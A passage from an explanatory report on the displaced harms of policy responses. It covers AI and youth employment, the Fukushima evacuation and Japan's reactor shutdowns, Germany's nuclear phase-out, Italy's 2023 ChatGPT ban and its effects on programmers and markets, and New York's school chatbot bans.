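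Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in earlier slumps. They measured how far young workers' employment in exposed jobs had fallen behind their employment in other jobs, then subtracted the same figure for older workers to remove any shock that hit exposed jobs equally at all ages. In employers' official records, young workers had fallen behind by about 16 percent between 2022 and late 2025. The figure was about 15 percent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and 18 percent for the 2008–09 recession and its aftermath, both before generative AI. The comparison is inexact because older workers in exposed jobs also lost ground in those slumps, but seem not to have this time. Unemployment is also low now. But in a household survey, Meng and Chen found a gap of either 12 percent or 2 percent, depending on how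 they combined the occupations.

Studies of the whole workforce have found little change. In 2025 Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, compared the shift in the mix of American occupations since ChatGPT appeared with the shift at the same stage after the internet arrived. The difference was only about one percentage point, and part of the recent shift had begun before ChatGPT. This is good evidence against mass displacement, but a fall in hiring among 22- to 25-year-olds is too small to show clearly in data on the whole workforce.

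Research by central banks has also found little job loss from AI so far. Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and colleagues, some of them at the Atlanta Federal Reserve and the Bundesbank, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). More than 80 percent reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three. Iñaki Aldasoro of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and colleagues found that AI raised productivity by about 4 percent at European companies that adopted it, without reducing employment. AI has improved a great deal since these economists gathered their data. Tyler Atkinson and Shane Yamco of the Dallas Federal Reserve found weaker employment among young people, which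 they traced to fewer people who had not been working entering jobs exposed to AI.

### The share that belongs to policy

In 2025, government policy directly caused at least a quarter of the announced job cuts, more than five times the number attributed to AI. The cause is hard to dispute, because nearly all of these cuts were federal, and the government announced them itself as the employer.

From January to August 2026, employers attributed 5,764 job cuts, about 1 percent of those announced, to tariffs, regulation, federal cutbacks or the end of the tax credit for electric cars. The true share must be higher. Non-profit organisations, many of which depend on government grants, announced 11,789 cuts in those months, but all employers together attributed only 3,227 to federal cutbacks. Non-profits probably listed other cuts with this cause under restructuring or closings.

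Employers attributed another 58 percent of the cuts to economic conditions, closings, restructuring or cost-cutting, and the counts don't show the underlying causes. A furniture maker that raised its prices because of a tariff on imported wood and lost customers could honestly give any of the four reasons. So could a company short of money because of high interest rates, or one losing business to a rival that uses AI. Policy might therefore account for anywhere from 1 percent to more than half of the year's announced cuts.

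The counts also leave out the young people whom companies did not hire, since no employer announces those. The main policy that might explain the missing hires is high interest rates, which the Federal Reserve uses to fight inflation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, argue that rates affect employment generally but are a poor explanation for a fall concentrated among beginners. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. Meng and Chen could not rule out interest rates with their data. On present evidence, AI is the more likely cause of part of the gap, but nobody has a defensible estimate of how much.

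Comparing countries might help, as it did with the gold standard, because European companies have the same AI models but different tariffs and interest rates. Early results conflict. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no decline in employment among young Danish workers that they could tie to employers' adoption of AI, while a French study found that companies were hiring fewer young people into jobs highly exposed to AI.

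## Evacuation and reactor closures after Fukushima

Many people have blamed radiation for deaths caused by the response to the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. The government evacuated more than 100,000 people, and most of them were still away four years later. Japan shut down its other reactors, and Germany closed eight of its own. The evacuation was reasonable given what officials knew in the first days, though they moved hospital patients disastrously. Keeping people away for years and closing the reactors probably did more harm than good.

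### The first four days

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami into northeastern Japan. Police have confirmed 15,901 deaths and list 2,519 people as missing, according to Euronews (2026). At Fukushima Daiichi the water flooded the emergency generators, which stopped the pumps that cooled the fuel. The cores of all three reactors that had been running largely melted within three days. Hydrogen explosions blew apart one reactor building on the afternoon of 12 March, another on the 14th and a third early on the 15th, according to Tamura City's *福島県の復興状況について* (2026).

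Officials widened the evacuation as conditions at the plant worsened. They evacuated everyone within 3 kilometres on the first evening, within 10 kilometres before dawn the next day, and within 20 kilometres by that night. On 15 March they told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. In April they added places further to the northwest, such as the village of Iitate, where rain and snow had brought down radioactive material.

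Officials knew very little when they ordered the evacuations. Most of the radiation monitors near the plant had lost power, and nobody could see inside the reactors. The government had a computer system for forecasting where fallout would go, but officials did not trust its forecasts without data on what the plant was releasing, and some families fled northwest under the plume. The plant's operator, TEPCO, did not confirm the meltdowns until May. On 25 March the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, Shunsuke Kondo, gave the prime minister a worst-case scenario in which used fuel stored at the plant also overheated. In that case, people up to 170 kilometres away might have had to leave, and others as far away as Tokyo might have wanted to.

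That did not happen, and the wind carried most of the radioactive material out over the Pacific, but nobody could have counted on either. UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that assesses radiation, estimated in 2013 that evacuation had spared some adults up to 50 millisieverts. People in Japan receive about 2 millisieverts a year from natural sources. By the usual rule of thumb, in which risk rises in proportion to dose, 50 millisieverts adds about a quarter of a percentage point to someone's lifetime chance of dying of cancer. Travelling 20 kilometres is far less risky than that for a healthy adult.

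The hurried evacuation was dangerous for hospital patients and nursing home residents. Patients from Futaba Hospital, less than 5 kilometres from the plant, spent many hours on buses to a school gymnasium with no medical equipment. A parliamentary inquiry counted at least 60 deaths by the end of March among patients from hospitals and nursing homes within 20 kilometres. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues followed the residents of five nursing homes in Minamisoma, north of the plant, and found that their death rate was 2.7 times as high after the evacuation as before it. Michio Murakami and colleagues estimated that the hurried move reduced the life expectancy of residents and staff at three homes by about twice as much as a dose of 100 millisieverts would have, while a prepared move would have reduced it hardly at all.

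Officials could therefore have evacuated healthy people at once and kept the patients indoors until ambulances and hospital beds were ready. This would have been hard, because lorry drivers refused to deliver food and medicine to the zone where people were supposed to stay indoors, and many nurses left with their own children. But a plan made before the accident could have dealt with both problems, and the lack of a plan did more damage than the decision to evacuate.

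### The deaths that Japan counts

A Japanese municipality certifies a death as "disaster-related" when its panel decides that the strain of the disaster caused it, for example through exhaustion in a shelter or interrupted treatment. The family receives up to 5 million yen. By the end of 2025 there were 3,810 such deaths from the 2011 disaster, according to the Reconstruction Agency's annual count, *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026). Fukushima prefecture had 2,350 of them, including 2,112 people over 65. Miyagi had 932 and Iwate 472, although the tsunami killed far more people there than in Fukushima.

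| Cause of death | Number | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake and tsunami | 15,901, and 2,519 missing | Police count |
| Strain of the disaster, Fukushima prefecture | 2,350 | Certificates, to end of 2025 |
| Radiation, residents | None documented | UNSCEAR's review |
| Radiation, plant workers | At least 2 | Cases the health ministry recognises |
| Radiation, worldwide and over a lifetime | 130 (range 15 to 1,100) | Projection from a model |

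The certificates don't separate the nuclear evacuation from the tsunami, but the neighbouring prefectures allow a rough estimate. Miyagi and Iwate had about one disaster-related death for every 12 people the tsunami killed. At that rate Fukushima would have had about 150 disaster-related deaths, so the nuclear accident and the evacuation together probably account for around 2,000. The number of certified deaths also differs from the number of excess deaths, because some of the people counted were very old and would have died within a year or two anyway, while some families never applied for certification. Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) mentions problems with how officials certify the deaths. Many panels started from a guideline, written after an earthquake in 2004, that a death more than six months after a disaster was probably unrelated.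 That guideline makes little sense for people who spent years in temporary housing.

The radiation figures are much smaller. In its 2020 report, UNSCEAR found no harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation, and it expects any future cancers from radiation to be too few to detect, according to the UN Information Service (2021). Doctors found many more thyroid cancers than expected in children from the area, but the committee believes this is because very sensitive ultrasound screening detected abnormalities that would otherwise go unnoticed. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group that opposes nuclear power, rejects this explanation, and Kataoka, in *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*, calls the committee's verdict "unilateral".

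Radiation from the accident could cause a hundred extra cancer cases over several decades without anyone detecting them, because cancer kills about a quarter of Japanese people. The projection of 130 comes from John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson at Stanford, who in 2012 assumed that every dose, however small, carries some risk. They calculated that the evacuation had prevented at most 245 radiation deaths. Adnkronos' *53,000 Fukushima N-Plant Workers Receive High Radiation* reports that the health ministry recognises 17 cases of illness among plant workers, at least two of them fatal. The compensation scheme gives workers the benefit of the doubt, so it is not certain that radiation caused even these two deaths.

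Even the highest estimate of the radiation deaths prevented is therefore about an eighth of the 2,000 deaths that probably resulted from the evacuation and its aftermath. But most of these people died over months and years of living away from home, not in the first days.

### Years away from home

The number of evacuees in Fukushima Prefecture peaked at 164,865 in May 2012 and was still 22,625 in May 2026. Four and a half years after the accident, about 85,000 of the 111,000 people whom the government had moved had not returned, according to South West Nuclear Hub's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident*. The government reopened an area only after it had restored basic services and expected people there to receive less than 20 millisieverts a year. Large towns such as Namie and Tomioka stayed closed until 2017. By 2025 the closed area had shrunk from about 12 percent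 of the prefecture to 2.2 percent (Fukushima Prefecture's *ふくしま復興・再生のあゆみ* (2025)).

Waddington, Thomas and colleagues, in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents*, asked how many people a government should have moved for the long term. They set the cost of a safety measure against the extra life it gives:

J = actual cost ÷ highest justifiable cost

A J above 1 means a measure costs more than it is worth. The highest justifiable cost comes from a quality-of-life index, which multiplies a person's remaining life expectancy by their income raised to a small power. People should accept a loss of income for a longer life as long as the index does not fall. If the power is roughly 0.1, nine more months for someone with 40 years left to live is 1.9 percent more life, and the index stays level if their income falls permanently by 17 percent. A measure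 that adds those nine months is worth having if it costs less than this.

By this test, relocation after the 1986 Chernobyl accident was justified only for people who would have lost about nine months of life or more by staying, which excludes 75 percent of the 335,000 people moved by the Soviet authorities and their successors. Even in the worst-hit towns near Fukushima Daiichi, people who stayed would have lost less than three months of life on average. Waddington and colleagues conclude that long-term relocation was unjustified for all 160,000 people.

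That conclusion is too simple. About 50,000 of the 160,000 people left without a government order, so the government had no order to withdraw for them. The researchers also used doses that experts estimated years later, and they used averages, which don't show the higher exposure of people who would have spent their days outdoors in the most contaminated places. Life expectancy doesn't measure whether a town has a school or a doctor, or whether parents can sleep. Three other researchers criticised the study in the same journal, which published a *Reply to Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson* (2018). But the gap between three months and nine is large enough to remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

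Officials deserve the benefit of the doubt for March 2011, but not for long after that. By the summer they had maps of the contamination and could have started offering people in the less affected towns a choice. Radiation fell steadily, and *15 ans après l'accident de la centrale de Fukushima Daiichi* (2026), by the French nuclear safety authority ASNR, finds that it has at least halved across the prefecture since 2011. Evacuation is a good response to uncertainty because a government can reverse it when it learns more, but Japan was slow to do so. Its long-term target of 1 millisievert a year made matters worse by convincing many people that a town at 5 or 10 was dangerous.

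### Japan's idle reactors

Japan's other reactors closed in stages rather than by a single order. Each has to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident neither the government nor local governors were willing to let them restart. World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* reports that nuclear output reached zero within 14 months. Apart from two reactors that ran for about a year, none restarted until 2015. Power companies burned imported gas, oil and coal instead, and raised their prices.

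In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi studied the effects of the higher electricity prices. Japan's regional power companies had depended on reactors to different degrees, so prices rose by up to 38 percent in some regions and much less in others. The economists compared 21 large cities and found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. Their method is close to difference-in-differences, but it uses the size of the price rise instead of dividing cities into affected and unaffected groups.

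In the 2019 version of the paper, the economists estimated at least 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in the cities they studied. Those cities held 28 percent of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean about 4,600 deaths, though the economists had data only for the cities. Some of the regions with the largest price rises had also suffered power cuts and earthquake damage, and it is hard to remove those effects completely from the estimate. But higher prices were not the only way the shutdown reduced electricity use. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka later studied the government's power-saving campaigns, which set different targets for different regions, and found more deaths on very hot days because people had turned off their air conditioning.

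World Nuclear News, a trade publication, ran a headline claiming that the shutdown did more harm than good because the higher prices killed more people than the evacuation. This is the wrong comparison, because closing the remaining reactors could only prevent another accident, not undo the one in 2011. The deaths from cold have to be weighed against the chance of another disaster.

By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years and had two disasters, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the chance of a disaster at one of Japan's 50 remaining reactors was roughly one in 140 a year. If the shutdown killed about 1,150 people a year, a second accident would have had to kill some 160,000 for running the reactors to cause as many deaths on average. Japan's reactors were more dangerous than most because they stand on coasts prone to earthquakes and tsunamis. But even if an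 accident was ten times as likely, it would have had to kill 16,000 people, about seven times the number of disaster-related deaths in Fukushima.

Keeping some reactors shut was justified. In 2024 Japan's nuclear regulator refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, and more than 900,000 people live within 30 kilometres of Tokai No. 2, near Tokyo. Checking every seawall and backup generator in 2011 was also sensible. A better policy would have finished those checks in months and reopened the safest plants first.

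### Coal in place of nuclear power in Germany

Germany's decision is a clearer example of displaced harm, because the country had suffered no accident and no shortage. A 2002 law had already set its reactors to close by about 2022. In autumn 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended their lives by an average of 12 years. Days after the Fukushima accident, it ordered the oldest reactors to stop. That summer parliament closed eight reactors permanently and required the other nine to close on set dates by the end of 2022.

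Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimated what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. Germany trades electricity with all its neighbours, so none could serve as an unaffected comparison. Instead, they trained a machine-learning model on power plant data for 2010 to 2019. The model predicts each plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable output and grid limits (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). They ran it with and without the closures and compared the results. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output, even though Germany was building wind and solar power quickly.

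The economists estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. In their 2019 working paper, they had estimated it at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 percent of it from some 1,100 extra deaths, which implies a value of about $7.6 million per death. The later, lower range shows how much such totals depend on the pollution model and the value assigned to a life.

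The subtraction for judging a policy now has real numbers for some of its terms. The €3 billion to €8 billion includes both the dearer electricity, which is a direct cost, and the harm from coal, which is displaced harm. What the closures prevented is the risk of an accident and some additional waste. The waste matters little, since Germany needs a permanent store for what its reactors had already produced. So the closures were worth having only if the yearly chance of an accident, multiplied by its cost, came to more than €3 billion to €8 billion:

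| Yearly chance of a disaster at the closed reactors | Cost of disaster that justifies €3 billion a year | Cost that justifies €8 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | €300 billion | €800 billion |
| 1 in 800 | €2.4 trillion | €6.4 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | €30 trillion | €80 trillion |

The middle row is roughly what the world's record implies for the eight to ten reactors that were shut during most of the period. In 2023 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at 23.4 trillion yen, then about €150 billion. A private think tank, the Japan Center for Economic Research, has estimated it at up to 81 trillion yen, or about €650 billion. Both figures are far below €2.4 trillion, which is close to Germany's economic output in 2011.

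Defending the closures requires assuming a much worse accident. Germany is densely populated, and a 2011 study that the renewable energy industry commissioned from Versicherungsforen Leipzig, an insurance research firm, put the damage at about €6 trillion. At a one in 800 chance a year, the expected damage would be €7.5 billion a year, enough to justify the closures on all but the highest estimates of their cost. But €6 trillion is close to the damage from the worst possible accident, and most accidents would be smaller, so the true expected damage is far lower. Jarvis and colleagues say that policymakers would have had to overestimate the danger significantly to think the closures worthwhile, and this arithmetic supports their conclusion.

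A better objection concerns the starting point. Two of the eight reactors, Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, had hardly run since 2007. If Germany would otherwise have followed the 2002 law rather than the 2010 extension, several of the others would have closed within a few years. The harm due to the 2011 decision would then shrink each year, although the harm from giving up nuclear power at all would not. Mark Delucchi, a researcher at Berkeley, made a different complaint in Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*. He said everyone already knew that coal did more harm than nuclear power, and the important question was how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. That is a fair question about new reactors, but Germany closed existing ones.

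### Later estimates and changes of policy

Newer estimates of the German death toll differ by a factor of four. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a 2025 preprint, gives 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of extra greenhouse gases. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, gives 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes by March 2026. Both imply about 25 deaths per million tonnes, so the gap comes mostly from how much extra pollution each one estimates. WePlanet assumes that fossil fuels replaced almost all the lost nuclear power. Jarvis and colleagues found that imports replaced a good part of it, which makes the lower figure more believable.

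The climate harm is also less certain than the deaths. Power stations in the European Union need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the number of permits is limited. Extra emissions from a German coal plant therefore leave fewer permits for everyone else, so lower emissions in other countries will have offset some of the increase.

Several governments have since changed course. After Russia cut off gas supplies to Germany in 2022, Germany kept its last three reactors running until April 2023, a few months past their closing date. South Korea suspended its plans to give up nuclear power, and Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Japan had restarted nine reactors by 2019, and its 2025 energy plan dropped the aim of depending on nuclear power as little as possible. Fuel prices and the war in Ukraine influenced these decisions more than studies of air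 pollution did.

Germany can no longer reverse much of its nuclear phase-out. In October 2025 engineers blew up the cooling towers of the Gundremmingen plant in Bavaria. WePlanet's *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?* uses the demolition to ask when policy will change. The Japanese reactors that companies kept in working order could restart after years idle. The harm from a closure lasts much longer once the owner has begun to dismantle the plant.

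### Which deaths people remember

The public came to remember the deaths from the evacuation as deaths from the nuclear accident. *573 deaths ‘related to nuclear crisis’* (The Daily Yomiuri, February 2012) reported that 13 municipalities around the plant had certified 573 deaths as disaster-related. The headline was defensible, since without the accident there would have been no evacuation, but someone who read only the headline would probably have assumed that radiation caused the deaths.

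Journalists also combine the tolls. On the 15th anniversary, the South China Morning Post carried a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo that the earthquake, tsunami and meltdown had together taken more than 22,000 lives. That total correctly adds the confirmed dead, the missing and the disaster-related deaths, but it groups the meltdown with a tsunami that killed most of those people. The Reconstruction Agency (2026) gave foreign reporters a total of 19,782 deaths and noted that this included disaster-related deaths.

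The deaths of Fukushima's evacuees are at least counted. People who died in cold Japanese flats or from German coal smoke have death certificates that list causes such as heart disease or pneumonia. No panel reviews their cases, and no family knows to apply. Deschenes points out that such a death is hard to trace to a particular power station, while Germans who lived through the fear after Chernobyl remember it well. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out. Jarvis told Grist that the debate had focused on electricity prices and carbon emissions, with air pollution a secondary concern.

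Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) compares this with transport. Road accidents kill more than 3,000 people a year in France, yet plane and train crashes cause more emotion because the deaths come all at once. Like drug regulators who delay a medicine, politicians who close a reactor rarely get blamed for the resulting deaths. A government that suddenly bans an AI tool will also rarely get blamed if whatever people use instead causes harm gradually.

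## Bans on chatbots in Italy and in schools

A government can reverse a website ban within hours, whereas Germany cannot quickly rebuild a demolished nuclear plant. Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in the spring of 2023 and got it back with better privacy controls. New York City's schools blocked it for about four months that year, lifted the block, and in September 2026 imposed a much broader ban on younger students. The Italian ban did fairly little harm and put useful pressure on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The case for the school bans is less clear, because they block chatbots that may help students as well as those that do their work for them.

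### The Italian order of March 2023

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the fault could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the leak from the press and opened an inquiry. On 30 March its president used an urgent order under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to make OpenAI stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

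The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a later decision in the same case, lists four objections. OpenAI had not properly told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no legal basis for using the data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, and it did not check users' ages, although it was meant for people over 13. The Garante threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the press release in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023).

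The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that OpenAI itself blocked Italian users. The company had little choice, because a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type. Anthropic also had little choice when it shut down Fable 5 three years later.

### What OpenAI changed

On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions, and OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the first seven (Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023)). OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had done so, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day. OpenAI had published an explanation of how it trained its models on personal data and linked to it where people would see it before signing up. Europeans could now fill in a form to object to the use of their data or ask for its deletion, and users could refuse to let OpenAI train on their conversations. Some of the changes also reached people outside Europe, according to ANSA's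 *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

OpenAI also changed its legal argument to rely on "legitimate interest", which lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's rights. The person has a right to object.

The Garante's conditions called for an age check that would keep out anyone who gave an age under 18, but OpenAI admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who confirmed that a parent had agreed. Children could also enter a false date of birth. OpenAI had no reliable way to correct false statements about people either, and said it was still researching one.

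OpenAI was slower to satisfy the Garante on the last two conditions, which were due after ChatGPT had returned. One was a national campaign to tell Italians how OpenAI used their data. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its technology chief, Mira Murati, and placed notices in two newspapers. The Garante objected that it had agreed to none of this, and in June it rejected OpenAI's plans for television and the press as inadequate. The other condition was proper age verification. In September OpenAI said it would use Yoti, a company that checks identity documents or estimates age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years.

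### The fine and the appeal

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 leak to the regulator, had trained its models without first establishing a legal basis, and had not run the campaign it had promised. The decision also covered unclear privacy notices and missing age checks.

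OpenAI appealed, and a Rome court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with its European base in one member country answers mainly to that country's regulator on matters that affect several countries. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became its European base on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended, and that the Irish regulator took over only ongoing ones. The judge ruled that the whole case should have moved to the Irish regulator because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision.

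The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga point out in an article described by the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). Its reasoning does not undermine the original ban either, since Ireland became responsible almost a year after it was imposed. But the Garante's punishment did not stand. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up Europe's record against generative AI as "One Fine, Zero Survivors".

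### Programmers without ChatGPT

Italy's ban came without warning and did not affect neighbouring countries, so it suited difference-in-differences studies well. Programmers were the easiest people to study because millions of them share their code on GitHub, a website that publicly records the time of every change to an open project.

Before the ban ended, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, released *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), a paper comparing 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. They concluded that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a computer appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy. Use of the harder-to-block part of Tor, a network that hides where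 users are, rose by about 9 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had lost time looking for a way around the ban.

The 50 percent fall applies only to releases, finished versions of a program that others can download, and only to users who listed an employer or other organisation. On a normal day about 2.4 percent of these users published a release, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points. About 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, so over two days the fall amounts to about 23 releases. Companies that postponed releases until Wednesday would have produced the same result. Total activity, code changes and the wider measure of output showed no significant fall even in this paper.

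The next version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced the first and reached a different conclusion. It used data on over 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on each side of the ban. It measured whether a developer had done any productive work on a given day, instead of reporting releases separately. The ban had no significant effect on developers as a whole, except that they closed fewer "issues", the reported faults and requests on a project's to-do list.

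They then split the developers by when they had joined GitHub. Those who joined in 2017 or later did slightly better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose about 2 percentage points from 23 percent, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Among more experienced developers, the chance of closing an issue on a given day fell from about 2 percent to 1.2 percent, though this result was only weakly significant.

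Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT's mistakes may have misled novices. They cite a study in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted novices, and the data are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The gain shrank after the second day, perhaps because some novices had regained access to ChatGPT.

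A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite for novices. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it, and matched Italian developers with similar ones abroad. Output, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4 percent in Italy during the ban. Among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered a month after ChatGPT returned. More experienced developers showed no significant change.

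| Study | Countries compared with Italy | Time covered | Change in Italy during the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | 2 working days before and after | Releases down 50% among users with an organisation; total activity unchanged |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days before and after | Total output unchanged; novices did more, experienced developers closed fewer issues |
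| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | France, Portugal | 8 weeks before, 4 weeks of ban, 4 weeks after | Output down 6.4%; novices down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Kreitmeir and Raschky's short study window, since software takes weeks to write. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Bonabi and colleagues found much the same effects in the first week of the ban alone. The studies also differ in how they define a novice, what they count as output and which countries they use for comparison. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same data to find out which difference matters.

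The 6.4 percent drop in output was also uneven. Output was clearly lower only in the first week of the ban, and less certainly lower in the fourth. The fourth week included a public holiday on a Tuesday, when many Italians also take the Monday off. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for official working days, which would not account for the extra day off. But some programmers got around the ban, so the measured effect is smaller than the effect of losing ChatGPT completely. The most reasonable reading of the three papers is a loss of a few percent, mostly among beginners.

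### Share prices

A much larger estimate comes from the stock market. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared Italian companies with similar European ones during the ban. Shares in the industries most exposed to generative AI, such as professional and technical services, did 8.7 percent worse, according to Washington University in St. Louis, where Jeremy Bertomeu teaches. Smaller and newer Italian companies lagged larger and older ones by about 7 percent.

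The fall in share prices is far too large to reflect only the profits lost during four weeks without ChatGPT. A share price reflects all the profits investors expect in future years, so if a company is worth 20 times its annual profit, losing a whole month's profit would reduce its value by about 0.4 percent. Investors might have feared a permanent ban or a government hostile to AI, but those fears should have faded once ChatGPT returned. Other bad news for Italian service companies that April could also have contributed.

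The peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), makes a narrower claim. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer profit forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between the buying and selling prices of shares also widened, a sign that investors were less sure of the shares' value. The published abstract does not mention the 8.7 percent. The comparison between analysts is more convincing than the one between share prices, because both groups were following the same company through the same news.

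Bertomeu criticised the Garante for acting without consulting the public or elected officials, and called for a cost-benefit analysis first. Those are fair requirements for a lasting rule, but a regulator that has just learned of a leak of payment details can reasonably act first if it soon sets conditions for ending the order. The Garante set those conditions in 12 days.

### New York's first school ban

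New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school computers and networks in January 2023 because it was worried about students' learning and about wrong or unsuitable answers. Schools could ask for an exemption, and students could still use ChatGPT on their phones or at home, where they did their homework. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, withdrew the ban. He wrote in Chalkbeat, an education news site, that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked how AI could help students and teachers.

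The ban was weak because it applied only at school, where teachers could see students copying from a screen and cheating was already hardest. The ban also gave an advantage to students with their own phones and laptops over those who relied on the school's. No one seems to have measured how the four-month ban affected learning, so neither the ban nor its withdrawal produced evidence for the next decision.

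### Chatbots that give answers and chatbots that give hints

Later research shows that the worry about learning was justified, at least for some chatbots. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (PNAS, 2025), describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Each class had four maths sessions. After the teacher's lesson, some students practised with only their books, some with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and some with a tutor built on the same model, GPT-4. The tutor had instructions from teachers to give hints, not the answer. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

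| Group | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score without AI, compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often asked it for the solution. They did better while they had it and worse once they lost it, and did not realise that they had learned less. The hints avoided the harm but did not raise exam scores. The experiment covered one subject in one school with a model from 2023, and today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths. A more accurate chatbot might not solve the problem, though, because students could still copy its answers.

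The same distinction casts doubt on one finding from Italy. Bonabi and colleagues reported that developers took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages during the ban, and treated this as a loss of learning. But they counted a language as learned when it first appeared in someone's project. A developer who asks ChatGPT to write a program in an unfamiliar language can meet that test without learning the language, much as the Turkish students did well in practice.

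Other experiments have found benefits. In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested a six-week after-school programme in which teachers guided secondary students as they practised English with a chatbot. The students did clearly better than those who were not offered a place, but they also had extra hours with a teacher, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the chatbot. Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford gave an AI assistant to human tutors, whose students were then 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and 9 points more likely if their tutor had been rated poorly.

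A Stanford review found that few of the papers on AI and learning could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026). Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did their work, but neither use helped consistently.

### The school bans of September 2026

On 2 September 2026 New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI use by students up to eighth grade (about age 14). It covers nearly 600,000 students, two thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students the same week, according to Klein's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Education Week, 2026).

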